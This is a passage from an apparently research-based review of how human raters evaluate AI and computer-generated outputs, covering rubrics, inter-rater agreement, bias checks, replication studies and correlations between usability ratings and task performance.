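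Researchers can also ask raters to guess who made each output, but the answers are hard to interpret. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who see art without labels tend to attribute the works they like to humans, whatever the real source. A rater may therefore guess "AI" because they dislike a picture, rather than dislike it because they think AI made it.

Raters' guesses about whether a human or an AI produced an output are most useful when they are no better than chance. Raters who can't tell the two apart can't systematically favour either source, even if each rater is prejudiced. If they guess well, the scores may contain some bias against AI, or the AI outputs may have real faults that revealed their source.

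Putting all outputs into the same plain format makes it harder for raters to guess who or what produced them, but it can remove something they should judge, such as the layout of a slide deck. One solution is to give the plain text to the people who rate accuracy and the original version to the people who rate presentation.

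## Do clear definitions and consistency checks reduce the bias?

Miah and Zhu argue that clear definitions, applied consistently, limit how much a rater's knowledge and experience influence the scores. Many researchers never define what they ask people to rate. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers on computer-generated text from 2000 to 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. In 279 evaluations the researchers didn't define the quality, and in 98 they didn't name it.

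Studies also use the same name for different qualities. Howcroft and colleagues found 15 different meanings of "fluency" and 10 of "readability". Some researchers used "readability" for how smoothly a text reads, and others used it for the text's usefulness or overall quality. These counts are rough, because Howcroft and colleagues often had to guess the meaning and didn't agree well on it (their alpha never rose above 0.25). Still, two studies that report readability scores of 4.2 and 3.9 may have measured different things.

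Fifty of the evaluations asked about several qualities in one question, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. If a text is grammatical but hard to read, that question has no correct score, so each rater has to decide which quality matters more.

### Turning a vague attribute into a rubric

If raters have to score programs from 1 to 5 for "how concise the solution is", one might count lines, another might object only to repetition, and a third might mark a program down for the long explanation that came with it.

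A rubric can prevent this by describing every score. For example, in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), native speakers rated fluency with a rubric in which 1 means largely unintelligible, 3 means clear but with some errors or awkward phrasing, and 5 means that the text reads as if a proficient native speaker wrote it. A rubric for conciseness could look like this:

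| Score | Description | Example: a 20-line program that reports the average salary in each department |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No unnecessary lines | Every line helps to produce the averages |
| 4 | Up to a tenth of the lines are unnecessary | Loads a package and copies a table, then uses neither (2 lines) |
| 3 | More than a tenth, up to a quarter | Also works out and prints the median salary, which nobody asked for (4 lines in all) |
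| 2 | More than a quarter, up to half | Writes out the same calculation for each department, where a loop would save 8 lines |
| 1 | More than half | Works out the averages, then does it again by a longer method (12 lines) |

A line is unnecessary if the rater could delete it, or replace the repeated block it belongs to with a loop, and the program would still do everything the user asked. Joining two lines into one doesn't count as removing a line. Raters ignore comments and score readability separately.

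In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), raters scored AI-written explanations from 1 to 7 using a rubric that described three bands, 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Because the bands overlapped, a 3 could mean either the best of the very bad explanations or the worst of the acceptable ones. The criterion for avoiding redundancy also required an explanation to agree with common sense, so a brief explanation that defied common sense had no obvious score.

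Even the conciseness rubric requires some judgement, because a definition can't give raters the knowledge they need to apply it. If a program includes two lines that check for missing salaries, an experienced programmer may consider them essential, while a beginner may count them as padding.

Miah and Zhu's rule, which compares the program's length with the textbook's answer, avoids this problem because anyone can count lines. But it gives a lower score to a program whose extra length comes from handling missing data properly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* makes the general point that mechanical rules, such as counting a keyword, are easy to repeat but usually capture less of what the researcher cares about.

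### How much do better definitions help?

Clear definitions can greatly improve agreement between raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students labelled 100 political texts using brief instructions, and their agreement (alpha) was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, with explicit rules about what to include and how to handle mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from knowing what they meant by instructions they had written themselves. Raters who only receive the finished instructions might improve less.

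A bad rubric can make human ratings much less accurate. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced people compared pairs of AI answers in 100 cases. With human-written rubrics, they chose the answer that the dataset recorded as better 92% of the time. With AI-written rubrics, they did so only 61% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%.

#### Judging whole answers or single sentences

Asking raters to judge smaller pieces of text can also make the task clearer. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, a third of them written by physicians and the rest by two older AI models. Three physicians judged each answer. They scored some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with detailed definitions and examples for both.

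| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

(The ranges come from two ways of combining the sentence scores.)

A physician can check a single claim about a drug against medical knowledge. Relevance is harder to judge one sentence at a time, because whether a sentence about diet is useful depends on the rest of the answer. When an answer omits a warning, raters have no sentence to mark down, which may be why agreement about risks was poor either way.

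The improvement in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. When the physicians judged sentences, average correctness was above 0.9 out of 1 for every source, and the coefficient, an adjusted kappa, doesn't correct for the chance agreement that such high scores produce.

Sentence-by-sentence judging also took longer, about 460 seconds per answer instead of 240. Bologna and colleagues found that scoring three sentences per answer instead of six took about as long as scoring the whole answer, and that the results correlated above 0.8 with the full scores. That is good enough for comparing AI systems over many answers. But if one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerously wrong, a random sample of three will miss it five times out of eight.

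#### Does the scale matter?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. The reliability of the students' average was 0.957 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.941 from 0 to 10 and 0.953 from 0 to 100, so the choice of scale seems to matter little.

However, averaging twelve students' ratings hides most of the difference in reliability between scales. Working backwards with the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. That difference, if it is real, might be noticeable in a study with one or two raters. The students could also use fractions on every scale, so someone who wanted to give 9 out of 10 could give 4.5 out of 5. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what happens when raters have to choose whole numbers.

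Reliability depended more on what the students were rating. On the scale from 0 to 5, the reliability of their average rating was 0.978 for the similarity of two sentences but 0.881 for answers to questions that test truthfulness. For a single student, this corresponds to a reliability of about 0.79 and 0.38, respectively.

#### Marking errors instead of giving scores

In the MQM format for translations, raters mark errors and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes MQM as more accurate than crowd workers' scores on a simple scale, but slower and more expensive. Part of that advantage probably comes from the raters, because MQM projects usually employ skilled people. Freitag and colleagues found that professionals ranked systems similarly with MQM and with a simple scale.

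The format still leaves room for severe and lenient raters. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 MQM ratings from professional translators and found that people who rated the same translations often produced quite different spreads of scores. After inspecting the data, the researchers suspected that the raters were doing the task correctly but disagreed about which errors were minor and which were major.

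### Where definitions fail

People can interpret even simple wording differently. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a researcher ran workshops with members of a community, wrote rubrics based on what they said, and used them to judge AI-generated images. A colleague who hadn't attended the workshops then applied the same rubrics. Their labels agreed 88% of the time for images of a Braille notetaker but only 64% of the time for images of a guide cane. Some of the disagreement came from an ambiguity that the researchers could have fixed by adding the words "at least one section", but nobody noticed it until the two people's labels were compared.

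A definition can also be too abstract for a small change to fix. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts rate 30 answers from an AI assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca. The definitions stayed on the screen throughout. One criterion was scope adherence, meaning whether the assistant kept to its intended scope and used its abilities appropriately. The experts could rate each answer "below target", "on target" or "above target". The most lenient expert marked one of the 30 answers below target, and the most severe marked 13.

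The same experts agreed far more on completeness, with a kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three criteria. For completeness, they had a definition, and the screen also showed what information each answer should contain. Judging completeness therefore mostly meant checking the answer against that information, whereas judging scope adherence required each expert to decide what the assistant should have attempted.

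#### A rubric that favoured AI essays

Raters can also apply a rubric as intended and produce a total that is easy to misread. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed scores that three university students of Korean gave to 30 argumentative essays. School students had written six of the essays and four AI models, all now outdated, had written the other 24. The rubric had 16 criteria and a maximum of 100 points. The AI essays averaged 71.79 and the students' essays 53.44, a lead of 18.35 points. These criteria contributed most to the lead or reduced it most:

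| Criterion | AI average minus student average |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other writing conventions | +4.72 |
| Suitable level of formality | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Enough evidence | +2.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

Correct spelling and suitable formality together account for 45% of the AI lead. Every rater gave every AI essay full marks for spelling and the other writing conventions. Half the rubric's points are for expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework it draws on. The weights don't explain the whole lead, though, since every AI model also beat the students on content and organisation, and Park and Han still found an AI lead with other weightings.

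The students' essays scored higher than the AI models' on natural phrasing and content creativity, and tied with the best model's on creative expression. The raters barely agreed about these three criteria, with an intraclass correlation for a single rater below 0.19 on each. Dropping them might make the total more reliable, but it would also increase the AI lead from 18.35 points to 23.34. The criteria that are easiest to define and agree on aren't always the most important, and in this case they were also the ones on which AI did best.

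Six student essays are too few to say much about students in general. The raters had helped write the rubric after learning which of an earlier set of essays came from AI, and they guessed each essay's source while scoring it. Their opinions of AI could therefore have affected both the definitions and the scores. Park and Han cite a 2007 study by Barkaoui of essays by learners of English. In that study, the choice of rating scale affected both scores and agreement, but differences between raters accounted for the largest share of the variation.

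### What each check can detect

Clear definitions don't guarantee that raters follow them, so researchers add checks. The table compares six common checks on three problems, assuming several raters.

| Check | Careless or drifting scores | One rater harsher than the rest | All raters overrate confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds | Partly | Yes | Only if someone checks the facts |
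| Hidden repeats | Yes | No | No |
| Overlapping assignments | Yes, if scores scatter | Yes | No |
| Adjudication | Yes, where raters disagree | Partly | No |
| Correction for severity | No | Yes | No |
| Repeating the study | Yes | Yes, with new raters | Only if the new raters are different enough |

#### Practice rounds

In a practice round, raters score a few outputs, compare their scores and discuss the differences, so they can find ambiguous definitions before the real rating starts. Bologna and colleagues ran two such pilots, in which physicians had to give their reasons whenever they disagreed strongly with the others.

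Practice doesn't always produce close agreement. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), five researchers recorded how 284 papers had used human raters to evaluate long texts. They reached 73% agreement after rounds of feedback, then worked separately. In a test on five papers, the three newer members matched the two leaders' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51.

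Howcroft and colleagues needed several rounds as well. With their first written instructions, alpha for the type of rating scale used in a paper was 0.08. They rewrote the instructions and added automatic checks for inconsistent entries, and alpha was 0.39 in the next test. The new instructions also changed the task somewhat, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

#### Hidden repeats

Researchers can detect drift as well as noise by having a rater unknowingly score some outputs twice. If the second scores are lower on average, the rater has become stricter. To detect this, researchers should show the same outputs near the beginning of the rating and again near the end.

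Most studies include too few repeats. Granqvist and colleagues repeated five questions, and the experts gave the same score 82% of the time. This suggests that carelessness wasn't the main reason they disagreed about scope adherence, although with only 35 questions in the set, they may have remembered some of their earlier scores. Bologna and colleagues repeated six answers, which they found were too few to draw conclusions. If the change between an answer's first and second scores typically varies by about one point, a study can detect a drift of about one point with six repeats and about 0.3 points with fifty.

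A rater who is always one point too harsh will pass this check perfectly.

#### Overlapping assignments

When two people score the same outputs, a constant difference between their scores shows that one is harsher, while scattered differences suggest noise or different interpretations of the rubric.

Researchers can compare how harshly two raters score even if the two never rate the same documents, as long as other raters overlap with both. For English-to-German translation, Riley and colleagues rotated seven raters so that A, B and C scored one set of documents, B, C and D scored the next, and so on. A can be compared with D through B and C, who scored both sets. For English-to-Chinese translation, one group of three raters scored half the documents and a separate group of three scored the rest. If one group had given lower scores, it would have been hard to tell whether its raters were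 harsher or its documents were harder to translate.

#### Adjudication

In adjudication, raters who disagree discuss the output until they settle on a score, or a third person decides. This catches oversights, because a rater who missed a false date will usually accept the correction. When the nine researchers led by Howcroft worked mostly in pairs, alpha for the type of rating scale was 0.51 instead of 0.39, but this took too much extra time to be practical.

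Discussion can also produce a score that mostly reflects the view of the more senior or more stubborn person, so the original scores are worth keeping. A majority vote avoids the discussion, but the majority's reading of a criterion isn't necessarily correct. In the drug discovery study, the votes on scope adherence mostly followed the experts who read the criterion leniently. When both raters miss the same error, there is no disagreement to adjudicate.

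#### Correcting for severe raters

Researchers can also adjust the scores afterwards. A common method is to convert each score to a z-score:

z = (score − the rater's average) / the standard deviation of the rater's scores

Suppose rater A gives three programs 5, 4 and 3, and rater B gives three other programs 3, 2 and 1. Both sets have a standard deviation of 1, so standardizing each rater's scores turns them into +1, 0 and −1. This correction is exactly right if B is two points harsher than A, but it hides a real difference in quality if B received worse programs. To distinguish these cases, we need more than the scores above, such as scores from different raters on the same programs. Assigning many programs to each rater at random also makes a large difference in quality unlikely.

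The method also assumes that a rater is equally harsh on everything, so it doesn't help with a rater who is harsh only on plain prose.

### Which rater should score which output?

Riley and colleagues used their translation ratings to find out how best to divide up the rating work. Three people had rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by picking different subsets of the ratings. They checked how often two simulated studies of the same design agreed. Two studies agreed if the second put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a statistically significant difference.

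The biggest improvement came from having one person score every system's translation of the same document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the chance that two studies would agree, compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction. Differences in severity between raters then cancel out, and a rater who dislikes the style of sports reports applies that dislike to every system's version of the same report.

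With a fixed budget, it was also better to collect one rating each for many documents than two each for half as many. Documents differ in which system handles them best, so a small selection can give a misleading ranking of the systems even if the ratings are excellent. However, researchers can't measure agreement if no two people score the same output. A sensible compromise would be to have two people rate a small share of the outputs.

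Dividing the work equally among raters made the German rankings more stable but the Chinese rankings less stable. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores helped most when the outputs had been badly assigned.

This advice is for people who want to rank systems using expert raters. Someone who needs to know whether a particular translation is safe to publish would do better to have several people check it.

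The stability of a ranking also depends on how many documents go into it. When pairs of Chinese raters ranked the systems on a single document, the correlation between their rankings averaged only 0.29. Over all the documents they had both rated, it was 0.85.

### What happens when researchers repeat the whole study?

The toughest of the six checks is to repeat the study with new raters. ReproHum, a multi-laboratory project, did this for published evaluations of computer-generated text, usually repeating one criterion from each. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) combines results for 26 such criteria. By its rough cut-offs, the scores repeated well for about a third of the criteria, moderately for about half and poorly for five.

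Some evaluations gave almost identical results when repeated. When raters judged how informative summaries were, the four sources scored 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18 the first time and 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19 the second. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) also found a pattern similar to the original when new raters ranked explanations by how well they covered the important points.

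Repeating a study sometimes reproduced the ranking but not the scores. In one study, raters scored questions and answers about children's stories for readability. The human-written ones averaged 4.95, and those from two AI systems averaged 4.71 and 4.08. In the repeat, the averages were 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14. These are between 0.6 and 0.9 points lower, probably because the new raters were stricter. The first system's original 4.71 therefore probably reflects the first group's leniency as well as the readability of its output.

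In other cases the ranking changed as well. In one study, raters looked for factual errors in definitions of scientific terms written by three AI systems. Both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions, respectively. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system that had looked best now looked slightly worse than the others. Each study used only two raters, who could search the internet but had to decide for themselves whether a definition was wrong.

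Belz and colleagues noticed that results tended to repeat better with more raters, simpler judgements and fewer possible answers, and somewhat better when raters compared outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. These patterns come from a small collection of very different studies, so they could have other causes.

The worst result came from a study in which two raters counted redundancies in texts, which is close to counting unnecessary lines under the conciseness rubric. Even when raters only have to count, they have to agree on what to count. The measure Belz and colleagues used also exaggerates differences between small numbers, so a change from one redundancy to two looks as large as a change from ten to twenty.

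Repeating a study can expose a bias that all the original raters shared, but only if the new raters don't share it. Läubli and colleagues used different kinds of rater to test the claim that machine translation had matched professional translators, and their results cast doubt on it. Another group of crowd workers might well have confirmed the claim.

### Can raters be consistent and wrong?

Hidden repeats would not have shown whether Miah and Zhu's only rater was always too generous about readability. Comparing several raters reveals a consistent bias in one of them, but not a bias they all share.

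Agreement between raters can be badly misleading, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the true quality of a set of reports has a variance of 1. Each rater also has a habit unrelated to quality, such as rewarding headings or confident language, which adds a variance of 1. Noise adds another 0.5. The two columns differ only in whether the raters have unrelated habits or the same one.

| | Unrelated habits | One shared habit |
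|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between one rater's scores and true quality | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Correlation between the average of four raters and true quality | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The raters who share a habit agree twice as well as those with unrelated habits, but their average score is a worse guide to quality. Averaging the scores partly cancels out unrelated habits but leaves a shared habit in place. Adding more raters who share the habit would barely help, because even without noise, the correlation between their average score and quality could not exceed 0.71.

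Practice rounds could move raters from the left column to the right. If the discussion leader likes headings and persuades everyone else to reward them, agreement will rise but the average score will become less accurate. Agreement will also rise if the discussion persuades everyone to ignore headings, but then the scores will become more accurate. The agreement coefficient alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

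*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested something similar with AI models as the raters. The researchers clarified rubrics without using any human scores, then checked whether the models agreed more with one another and with human experts. On a set of news summaries, alpha between the models rose by at least 0.05. Their agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement was tiny. On HealthBench, the clarified rubric didn't detectably increase agreement even between the models. On the summaries, then, the models became more consistent without getting closer to the experts' judgement, though human raters might respond differently and the experts' scores aren't perfect either.

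The physicians who rated answers in Bologna and colleagues' study may have shared a bias. When they judged whole answers, they agreed fairly well about correctness (0.74), and they gave physician-written answers 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the two AI models. When the same raters judged individual sentences, the physician-written answers scored 0.99. These answers were shorter than the models', and the researchers suspect that the raters had mistaken length and polish for correctness.

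Another possibility is that raters marked whole answers down for leaving out something important, which they couldn't do when judging one sentence at a time. In that case, the 0.78 might better reflect whether the answers told patients what they needed to know, and the 0.99 might be too high. Either way, good agreement on whole answers did not indicate how much a different way of asking would change the result.

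*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns that a rule for unclear cases, such as always labelling them "no", may raise agreement while making the labels less valid. For example, suppose a rubric requires raters to give full marks for accuracy whenever they can't tell whether a claim is true. Raters who know little about the subject would then agree almost perfectly, because they would give full marks to nearly every claim, including false ones.

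A better test is to include some outputs whose faults the researchers already know. They could put the bridge summary, with its false "six months", among the practice items and a version with different details in the main set. If all the raters gave the summary a 5 for accuracy, they would agree perfectly, but the researchers would know not to trust their accuracy scores.

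## How closely have users' ratings matched time and errors in usability studies?

Usability researchers study how well people can use a piece of software or equipment. They watch people carry out set tasks, record their times and errors, and ask them for ratings. Since the early 1990s, they have compared those ratings with the times and errors. Most of the ratings describe the system or the experience of using it, not a finished piece of work. Even so, these comparisons are the longest-running test of whether people's opinions match objective measures, and researchers have disagreed about the result almost from the start.

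### Do people prefer the system they work best with?

Nielsen and Levy (1994), in *Measuring usability*, reviewed 57 published studies to compare preference measures, which record how much users like a system, with performance measures, which record how well they can use it. In about three quarters of cases, both kinds of measure favoured the same system. Choosing between two systems at random would pick the one users performed better with half the time.

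In the column *First Rule of Usability? Don't Listen to Users* (2001), Nielsen reports a correlation of 0.44 between performance and preference across 113 pairs of systems. A later study of websites found a correlation of 0.53. Nielsen calculates that even the higher figure means users' preferences explain only about a quarter of the variation in performance (0.53 squared is 0.28). Nielsen still recommends asking users for their opinions, but only after they have used the design, because people who have only looked at it tend to comment on surface features, such as a spinning logo.

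However, in a 2000 study by Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk, 87 people searched for information to solve 20 tasks about programming problems, and the correlation between completion time and the quality of the solutions was negligible. People may finish quickly because the answer came easily or because they settled for a poor one. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) reports that the team also found no correlation in a selection of conference papers. The team advised researchers to measure effectiveness (whether people get the right result), efficiency (how much time or effort they need) and satisfaction separately.

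A small earlier experiment suggests that how well ratings match times depends on the rater. Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, had twelve people look up customers' account numbers using typed commands, a two-level menu and a scrolling list. All twelve rated the typed commands lowest, and these were also the slowest. But five rated the list best, although people were faster with the menu. Participants' experience with computers predicted whether their ratings matched their times. However, Kissel tested several survey answers as predictors on only twelve people, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

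### Raw data from 73 studies

Nielsen and Levy could record only which system each study favoured, because the published papers lacked the statistics they needed. Hornbæk and Law therefore requested the raw data behind 386 papers from 2003 to 2005. They obtained 73 usable datasets covering more than 2,000 people. They set the signs so that a positive correlation means better results on one measure go with better results on the other.

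| Measures compared | Studies | Average correlation | Studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 54 | 0.247 | 87% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 45 | 0.196 | 81% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 39 | 0.164 | 86% |

These correlations are weak. With a correlation of 0.196, the more efficient of two randomly chosen users would also be the more satisfied only about 56% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped data. But most studies point in the same direction, and the differences between systems weren't trivial. The systems people preferred were about 20% faster to use than the others and had error rates of about 13%, compared with 18% for the rest. Hornbæk and Law offer both a "half empty" and a "half full" interpretation.

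Hornbæk and Law compared simple clicking tasks with searches and with problem-solving. They found no sign that correlations between the measures weakened as tasks got harder, though some researchers had expected this. How researchers had measured effectiveness mattered more. Most had counted errors or completed tasks, but six had assessed the quality of the work, in one case by asking an expert. None of those six found a significant correlation between effectiveness and efficiency.

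Those six studies come closest to comparing manual quality ratings with completion time, so their result counts against expecting the two to agree. But it isn't strong evidence that they are unrelated, because the average study in the collection had only 32 participants, and with so few people a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant.

### Errors along the way and errors in the result

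Hornbæk and Law also separated errors made during a task from errors in its result. For example, someone filing an expense report might open the wrong menu three times before finding the right form (errors during the task), then submit it with 540 euros instead of 450 (an error in the result).

Errors along the way had an average correlation of 0.441 with efficiency, compared with 0.155 for errors in the result. (Both are positive because few errors and short times both count as good.) The main reason is that errors along the way take time, as when a user opens the wrong menu and has to back out of it. In some of the experiments, a task ended only when the user clicked on the correct object, so every miss made the task longer. An error in the result, such as a wrong amount, takes no longer to type than the right answer, and a user who doesn't notice the mistake spends no time fixing it.

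Part of the 0.441 therefore comes from overlap between the measures, as with attempts and completion time in Miah and Zhu's study, where each failed attempt was an error on the way to completing the task.

### Do users know how well they did?

Some of the 73 studies asked people directly how accurate or how fast they had been. In six studies, people's assessments of their own results correlated with measured effectiveness at 0.22 on average, with a range of −0.23 to 0.80. In five studies, ratings of speed correlated with measured time at 0.30 on average, and two of the five correlations were negative. Neither average differed significantly from zero, and Hornbæk and Law conclude that users' perceptions are generally not correlated with the objective measures.

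That conclusion is too strong. Both averages are higher than the satisfaction averages in the table above. Those differed from zero because they came from many more studies. With only five or six scattered results, we can't tell whether there is no relationship or a moderate one. The results do show that people's estimates of their own speed or accuracy can't substitute for measurements.

In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro examined how people rate tasks they have failed, using a much larger collection of 19,576 task attempts. Users rated each attempt, usually for ease or satisfaction. They failed about 29% of the attempts and still gave 14% of those failures the highest possible rating. Sauro says one major reason is that people don't always know they have failed.

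| Rating | Share of users who had completed the task |
|---|---|
| Highest possible | 83% |
| Any rating | 71% |
| Lowest possible | 22% |

In these tests, 71% of users succeeded overall. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher among users who gave the highest rating and 49 points lower among those who gave the lowest, so a very bad rating was a much better sign of failure than a very good rating was of success.

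### Ratings right after a task and at the end

In *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, Sauro and Lewis (2009) reported much stronger correlations than Hornbæk and Law had two years earlier. Their data came from 90 usability tests, mostly run by companies on products such as printers, accounting software and websites. A typical test had about ten users, who did tasks such as creating an expense report or loading paper into a printer. Depending on the test, users rated each task right after finishing it, filled in a questionnaire about the whole product at the end, or did both.

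Here a negative correlation with time or errors means that users who took longer or made more errors gave lower ratings.

| Correlation of ratings with | After each task, average of seven calculation methods | After each task, using each user's averages | End of test, using each user's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Time | −0.47 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Errors | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.16 |

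The middle column gives a fairer comparison with the end-of-test ratings. A user gives only one rating at the end of a test, so Sauro and Lewis could calculate those correlations in only one way, and the middle column uses the same method for the ratings given after each task. People usually quote the first and last columns, which makes the timing of the rating look very important. Using the middle column instead reduces the difference between the correlations with time from 0.22 to 0.18.

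The two kinds of rating also came from partly different tests. Sauro and Lewis had every measure, including both ratings, for 325 people in 13 studies. Among these people, time correlated almost equally with the ratings given after each task (−0.24) and the rating given at the end (−0.23). The correlations were 0.43 and 0.35 for completion, and −0.34 and −0.23 for errors. Combining people from different tests makes time harder to interpret, because five minutes may be fast for one set of tasks and slow for another. When a rating is given probably matters, but less than the usual comparison suggests.

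Questionnaires given after a task ask different questions from those given at the end of a test. One post-task questionnaire asks whether users are satisfied with the amount of time the task took, so its answers should be somewhat related to measured time. A common end-of-test questionnaire asks whether users would like to use the system frequently. Someone who files one expense report a year might say no, even if they finished the test quickly. Sauro and Lewis suspect that end-of-test ratings also reflect past use, the brand and customer support, and they cite evidence that the last task can influence these ratings too much.

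How closely ratings match errors can depend heavily on what people are asked to rate. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people practised with a computer agent and then took a test. Those who made larger errors were less satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39), but satisfaction with the agent was nearly unrelated to error size (−0.07). *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) gives two possible reasons for such mismatches in research on systems that explain themselves. People's reports may generally differ from their behaviour, or researchers may be asking about something too far removed from that behaviour, and earlier studies hadn't settled which.

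### Why averages agree better than single scores

Suppose four people carry out the same three tasks with one program and rate each task from 1 to 7.

| Task | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 s, rated 7 | 70 s, rated 3 | 150 s, rated 7 | 150 s, rated 3 | 110 s, rated 5 |
| B | 80 s, rated 6 | 80 s, rated 2 | 160 s, rated 6 | 160 s, rated 2 | 120 s, rated 4 |
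| C | 90 s, rated 5 | 90 s, rated 1 | 170 s, rated 5 | 170 s, rated 1 | 130 s, rated 3 |

When average times for the tasks are compared, each extra ten seconds goes with an average rating one point lower, so the correlation is −1. Across the twelve single observations, the correlation is only −0.08, so a person's time barely predicts their rating. Somebody who took 150 seconds could have given a 7 or a 3.

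User 1 is fast and rates generously, user 2 is fast and rates severely, user 3 is slow and rates generously, and user 4 is slow and rates severely. These differences between people are much larger than the differences between tasks, and speed is unrelated to generosity in this group. Averaging over the same four people for each task cancels the differences between people and leaves only the effect of the task.

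Sauro and Lewis found a milder version of this when they calculated the correlation between time and the ratings given after each task in several ways:

| Correlation between time and rating | Invented data | Sauro and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Across all single observations | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| Across users, within each task | 0 | −0.39 |
| Across users' averages | 0 | −0.43 |
| Across tasks, within each user | −1 | −0.52 |
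| Across task averages | −1 | −0.56 |

The two highest correlations in the real data come from comparing tasks, either as rated by one person or as averaged over everyone. Both methods remove differences in how fast people work and how generously they rate. Which correlation to use depends on the question. The correlation across task averages helps a designer who wants to know which tasks annoy people. To guess from someone's rating whether they struggled with a particular task, we need the correlation across users within that task.

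Averaging usually strengthens a correlation, but not always. In one of the datasets that Sauro and Lewis print, eight users did four tasks. The correlation between time and rating works out at −0.67 across the 32 observations, but −0.39 across the four task averages. With only four averages, one unusual task can change the result greatly.

The effect can also be much larger. In *Predicting Task Completion with the System Usability Scale*, Sauro compared users' scores on a questionnaire at the end of a test with the share of tasks they had completed. Within single tests, the correlation was usually between 0.2 and 0.3. Sauro then grouped 833 users from many tests by completion rate, rounded to the nearest 10%, and averaged the scores in each group. The correlation across the groups was 0.9. Users who completed nothing gave an average score of about 40 out of 100, and those who completed everything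 gave about 70. Even so, one person's score is a poor guide to how many tasks that person completed.

Rummel (2017), in *Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times*, found a similarly close match between satisfaction and completion time across 68 tasks in business software. For each task, Rummel averaged the satisfaction ratings of 14 to 18 people and split their completion times into two main parts, the minimum time needed to click through the task and the extra time a typical user spent working out what to do. Together these explained 66.5% of the variation in average satisfaction, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.8.

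Rummel left out tasks that half or more of the users failed, and users gave every rating right after the task. The kind of software may also affect how closely ratings match task time. People filing an expense report want to finish, so delays annoy them, but someone exploring a game may enjoy taking longer.

Differences in aggregation explain much of the difference between Nielsen and Levy's findings and those of Hornbæk and Law. Nielsen and Levy compared whole systems, using results that the original researchers had averaged over users. Hornbæk and Law used the least aggregated data they could get, often one person's time and rating. Users can favour the better-performing system three times out of four even if the correlation between individual users' ratings and performance is only about 0.2. Miah and Zhu's comparison of easy, medium and hard tasks also used group averages.

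### What noise does to a correlation

Averaging also reduces noise, and noise lowers correlations. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The true correlation is the one we would see if both measures were free of noise. If it is 0.6 for ratings and completion times, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the times 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.38. This is 0.6 multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (√0.4, or about 0.63).

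Random noise in users' ratings or task times pushes the correlation between them towards zero, an effect called attenuation. A correlation compares how much two measures vary together with how much each varies in total, and noise adds to the total variation without making the measures rise and fall together.

Combining this with the Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging can raise the observed correlation. If single ratings and single times both have a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as only 0.18. Averaging ten of each raises both reliabilities to about 0.81 and the observed correlation to about 0.49, even though the people and their opinions are the same.

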